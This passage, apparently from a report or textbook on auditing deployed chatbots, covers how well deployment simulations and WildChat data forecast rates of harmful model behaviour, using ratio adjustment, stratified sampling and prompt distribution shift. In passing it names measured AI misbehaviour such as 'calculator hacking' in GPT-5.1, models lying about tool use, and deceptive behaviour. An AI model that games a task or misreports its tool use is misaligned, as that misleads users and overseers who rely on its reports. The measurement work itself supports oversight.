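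Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period and concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks might have given better forecasts. An auditor who reports on a past period instead needs a sample spread over all of it.

### Correcting a forecast with a measured rate

The study's figures allow a simple correction that resembles calibration. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, which was already in use, they got a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. If the simulation is wrong by the same factor for the next model, GPT-5.4's rate should be

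$$36.5\times\frac{56.0}{37.6}\approx 54.4$$

This is much closer to the measured 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. Survey statisticians call this a ratio adjustment. For the nine harms in the table, the adjustment reduces the median error from a factor of 1.49 to 1.25, compared with 1.35 for the no-change forecast. Nine harms and one new model are too few to prove much, and the forecast for extremism remains 3.5 times too low.

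The two simulated rates also help explain why a real rate changed. Hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 in the simulation and from 17.8 to 39.0 in real traffic, so most of the increase probably came from the new model. Harassment barely changed in the simulation, falling from 37.6 to 36.5, but rose by 13% in real traffic. Different conversations may explain that rise, or the simulation may have missed something about the new model.

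OpenAI continued to use the method in the GPT-5.5 system card, where it forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 responses but acknowledged that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. Comparing two models in the same simulation is more reliable because many errors affect both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

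### Harms too rare for a uniform sample

In a uniform sample of 700,000 responses, a new kind of misbehaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear 20 times on average, and at least ten times with a probability of 99.5%. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic and treated this as evidence that none was more common than 2.86 per 100,000. This assumes that their automated search detects anything that appears ten times. The only real test of that search was calculator hacking, which it would have detected in GPT-5.1 before release.

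OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss. They therefore suggest stratified sampling for future work.

The possible gain depends on how well a flag identifies conversations where misbehaviour is likely. A flag as good as the one in the worked audit would cut the variance of the estimated self-harm rate by about 46%. A flag that marked only 1% of conversations and caught 95% of the failures would cut it by about 90%, so 70,000 responses would give nearly as precise an estimate as 700,000 drawn uniformly.

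In a simulation, researchers draw the sample before the new model responds, so the flag can't use its response. The flag can use the user's messages and the old model's reply, but these may not predict a failure that first appears in the new model, as calculator hacking did with GPT-5.1. A substantial share of the sample therefore needs to come from unflagged conversations.

### WildChat as a stand-in for current traffic

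Outside researchers cannot usually get a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, whose users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour, compared with 50% for guessing.

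These are good average results for conversations two to three years old, but some individual forecasts had large errors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found a correlation of 0.65. For 95% of the forecasts, the error was at most about 11-fold in either direction. The forecasts were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

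The likely reason is that WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. If an operator published its traffic by category and conversation length, outsiders could calibrate WildChat to those totals. This would reduce the weight of the greetings, but it could not supply the long sessions with tools that are missing from WildChat. It also would not correct for any difference between people who agreed to publish their chats and people who would not. Sheahan and Carroll had expected the shared chats to underrepresent sensitive uses.

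Forecasting from WildChat is also harder outside the company, because the judge normally uses the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When Williams and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the average error for the deceptive kinds of misbehaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

### How different groups of prompts can be

WildChat records when and roughly where each user wrote, so it can also be used to measure how much prompts differ between groups. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used 479,000 of its English prompts to create 192 pairs of groups that differed in time, type of user or place. They compared the prompts in each pair using MAUVE, a measure that is near 1 for similar collections of text and near 0 for very different ones. They then trained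 81 small models, each on the prompts and answers of one group, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the group being tested and judged which were better.

| Difference between the groups | Average MAUVE | Model from the other group lost | Model from the other group won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user (how early and how often they used the service) | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
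| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |
| None (random samples) | 0.96 | not reported | not reported |

The prompts clearly differed far more than random samples would. The losses are harder to interpret, because they were twice as high between types of user as between periods, even though the prompts differed less. This may be partly because the models in the time comparisons shared much of their training data. The study does not report a comparison with models trained on random samples, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the prompts.

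Either way, the losses concern the answer quality of small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, not harm rates, and a large deployed model trained on far more varied data may react quite differently. The change in prompts over time matters more to an auditor. In a small sample that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer, with more detailed formatting instructions. A classifier that sorts transcripts by subject would not detect such a change, so calibrating to its totals would not correct for any effect on the harm rate.

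An auditor also cannot use a measure such as MAUVE to predict how much the harm rate will change, because that depends on which requests become more common. If 5% of the invented chatbot's traffic moved from coding to writing, the overall harm rate would rise by 0.005 percentage points, compared with 0.245 points if the same 5% moved to role-play.
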